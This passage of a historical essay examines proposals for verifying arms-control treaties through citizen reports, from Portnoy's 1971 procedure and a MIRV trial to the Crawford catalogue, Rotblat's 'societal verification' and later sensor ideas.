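Portnoy gave the job of checking the facts to the accused country's main rival. His procedure had three steps:

1. The authority forwards reports about one country to its adversary, which compares them with satellite photographs and information from spies, and decides which to pursue.
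2. The accused country hears the evidence and explains itself. It can submit documents and, when necessary, allow inspectors to visit.
3. If it cannot or will not show that it has complied, or put the violation right, it faces sanctions.

He did not specify the sanctions or who would impose them.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union had obvious advantages in checking reports about each other. Both had satellites and large intelligence services that no international body could match, and each had a strong reason not to overlook the other's cheating. But they could check only reports about things their intelligence services could see. Suppose the authority receives 5,000 mistaken reports a year and inspectors can make 250 visits. If the reports describe new missile silos, satellite photographs may eliminate nearly all the mistaken reports and leave the true ones.

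If the reports describe work inside factories, the rival may have no other information about that work. It could still cut the number of letters to 250 by dropping 95 percent of them, but it would probably drop about 95 percent of the true ones too. A true letter would then have about a 5 percent chance of leading to a visit, the same as if the authority had drawn letters at random. Portnoy expected informants to help most with research and production, where this problem would be worst.

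The rival would also have reasons to judge unfairly. Let *p* be the probability that a report is true, *L* the cost of missing a violation, and *c* the cost of a needless inspection. An inspection is worthwhile if:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or *p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

A neutral judge who thinks that missing a violation is 100 times as bad as a needless inspection will order an inspection when the chance of a violation is above about 1 percent. But the accused country bears most of the burden of a needless inspection. If its rival bears only a tenth of that burden, the rival will demand an inspection when the chance is above about 0.1 percent. The rival may even gain from the inspection by learning military secrets, and it could plant a report to get one.

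Portnoy acknowledged that the letters might reveal lawful military secrets, and that making an adversary the sole judge could produce constant controversy. He first answered that countries that had freely signed a treaty would want to preserve it and so would not make unreasonable demands. He cited a 1968 study by R. D. Burns of treaties between the world wars, which found many violations of treaties imposed by victors and relatively few of freely negotiated ones. But the imposed treaties also tended to have more inspection, so inspectors may simply have caught more of the cheating.

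He then admitted that international politics does not regularly follow this logic. One country might sincerely believe that it needed an inspection while the other saw only an attempt at espionage. He therefore wanted to use citizens' reports only to supplement other methods at first, and to rely on them more as the two sides gained confidence in the procedure.

Governments have sometimes been too reluctant to accuse each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it. The convention took effect in 1997, and in the next 25 years no member made such a demand. Governments probably feared being wrong in public or, if they were right, revealing how they knew. Under Portnoy's procedure, a true report could go no further if the only government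 allowed to pursue it preferred to keep quiet.

A rival government may also believe a false report because the report fits its suspicions. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. American officials relied on his account to argue for war in 2003, although their intelligence services had hardly any direct contact with him. UN inspectors visited a site he had described and found no evidence of the laboratories, and he later admitted that he had made the story up. The German and American governments had far more resources to check his story than an inspectorate would have to check an ordinary letter.

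Portnoy's procedure would also have made reporting more dangerous. A Soviet machinist who wrote to the international authority would in effect have been writing to American intelligence, an accusation Soviet prosecutors would have made under any procedure. The accused government would hear about his report at the second step. The authority could remove his name, but the details might still identify him, and the Americans would want to know who he was before deciding whether to believe him.

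### A trial on multiple warheads

Portnoy proposed trying the scheme on a ban on MIRVs, missiles carrying several warheads that can each be aimed at a different target. They worried him because a country could greatly increase its striking power without building more missiles, which might tempt it to attack first. The United States had begun to deploy them on land and would soon put them on submarines. Portnoy believed the Soviet Union had begun testing its own.

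Each side could detect the other's missile tests from outside, so Portnoy made a test ban the main check on the Soviet Union. Congressional debates, budgets, contracts and the press would be the main check on the United States. Citizens would help check missiles already in place, because a satellite could not count the warheads inside a missile. An inspector could count them only from within a few feet, and Portnoy thought neither side was likely to let foreigners get that close.

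He wanted to run the trial through a continuing version of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which the two countries were already holding. Newspapers in both countries would periodically publish the agreement, and a small committee would write the publicity, subject to either government's veto. Each country would post test letters inside the other. Staff borrowed from the United Nations would receive and sort the mail, and either government could raise a serious report at the talks.

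This was a cautious way to start, since neither country would have depended on informants. But the people who knew how many warheads a missile carried were mostly the specialists who assembled and maintained it. Many were soldiers, and all had passed security checks. They were very different from the random network of mechanics and clerks Melman had imagined. If no letters arrived, neither government would have known whether its rival was complying or the rival's missile crews were afraid to write.

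Nobody tried Portnoy's proposal. In 1970 American negotiators had offered to ban MIRV tests and deployment if the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection. The Soviet side refused inspection and proposed a ban on production and deployment that would have allowed testing. The talks were secret, so Portnoy could only guess what they covered. The 1972 agreement did not limit MIRVs, and the Soviet Union first flight-tested its own the following year, later than Portnoy had thought. The 1991 START treaty eventually let inspectors count the warheads on selected missiles up to ten times a year, with covers to hide the details. Portnoy had thought such close inspection unlikely and had wanted citizens to help with this work.

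### Eight proposals out of 296

By 1982, the catalogue that Crawford and colleagues compiled for Canada's defence department contained 296 verification proposals. Only eight of them are in its chapter on "non-physical/psychological inspection". All eight came from individual writers rather than governments, and they date from 1961 to 1963, although the compilers paid most attention to the ten years before 1982.

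The chapter undercounts later work because it omits Galtung and Portnoy. It also lists Bowen's 1963 article under the monitoring of records, and its summary leaves out his hope that a few idealistic scientists would expose a secret project. Still, the chapter includes no government proposals, which is consistent with other evidence that negotiators ignored the idea.

Crawford and colleagues divided non-physical inspection into an active form, questioning, and a passive form, voluntary reporting, and noted that some systems combined the two. They also distinguished international systems from national ones, in which a country's own authorities collect the reports. A national system would avoid foreign intrusion, but other countries would have less reason to trust it.

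Melman, Gerard and Wiesner each made one of the eight proposals, and Bohn made two. Wiesner's was one of the most demanding, since it would let inspectors question any citizen about possible violations, perhaps with an exception for heads of state. A treaty could make it a crime to refuse to answer or to lie.

The other three appeared in the proceedings of the December 1962 symposium to which Bohn contributed:

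- **Karl Deutsch**, a political scientist, wanted leaders to remind citizens of their duty to report on the most solemn national occasions, such as 4 July in the United States and 7 November in the Soviet Union. He hoped that people would stop feeling obliged to keep a violation secret.
- **E. B. McNeil** listed fourteen possible techniques for detecting violations or the intention to commit them, including questionnaires, LSD, brainwashing and electrodes in the brain. He admitted that several might be too intrusive. As a practical minimum, he suggested training inspectors to observe people as clinical psychologists do.
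- **T. C. O'Sullivan** proposed four levels of "social inspection". They ran from psychological and physiological examinations of a small national elite, through contact with a wider group and the study of organised activities, to reading newspapers and professional journals.

Deutsch supported his optimism by citing polls in which, he said, 50 to 80 percent of people in several Western countries were ready to tell foreign inspectors "national" secrets about evasion. He was probably referring to Evan's poll, which gave those figures for Britain and the United States, but Evan had not asked about national secrets.

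All these writers mainly wanted to get more information out of people. Crawford and colleagues describe no method in their summaries for sorting a large number of reports, a problem that Portnoy tried to solve.

### Societal verification

The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944 and helped found the Pugwash movement, revived the idea in the early 1990s as "societal verification". He wanted a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons to give every citizen the right and duty to report violations, alongside technical inspection. His 1992 article cites Bohn, Szilard, Portnoy and Evan's poll, though it wrongly places Bohn's 1956 memorandum in Melman's book. Portnoy had thought that the fewest people might know of a violation under a complete ban, which was the kind Rotblat proposed.

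Rotblat campaigned for Mordechai Vanunu, the Israeli technician who gave the *Sunday Times* an account and photographs of Israel's secret nuclear weapons work in 1986. The newspaper had a nuclear physicist, Frank Barnaby, question him at length before publishing. Independent experts can therefore check a detailed report without help from a rival government, at least if they can meet the informant and he brings evidence. Israeli agents kidnapped Vanunu before the story appeared, and he spent eighteen years in prison.

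In 2012, Bansak traced the idea back to Melman and suggested that ordinary people could now contribute measurements as well as reports. For example, they might download an app that turned their phones into detectors of underground nuclear tests. This could reduce the problem of false reports, because one faulty phone would stand out against thousands of others nearby. But nuclear tests were already the easiest violation to detect, and inspectors would still have to decide whether to believe a machinist who reported a suspicious drawing.
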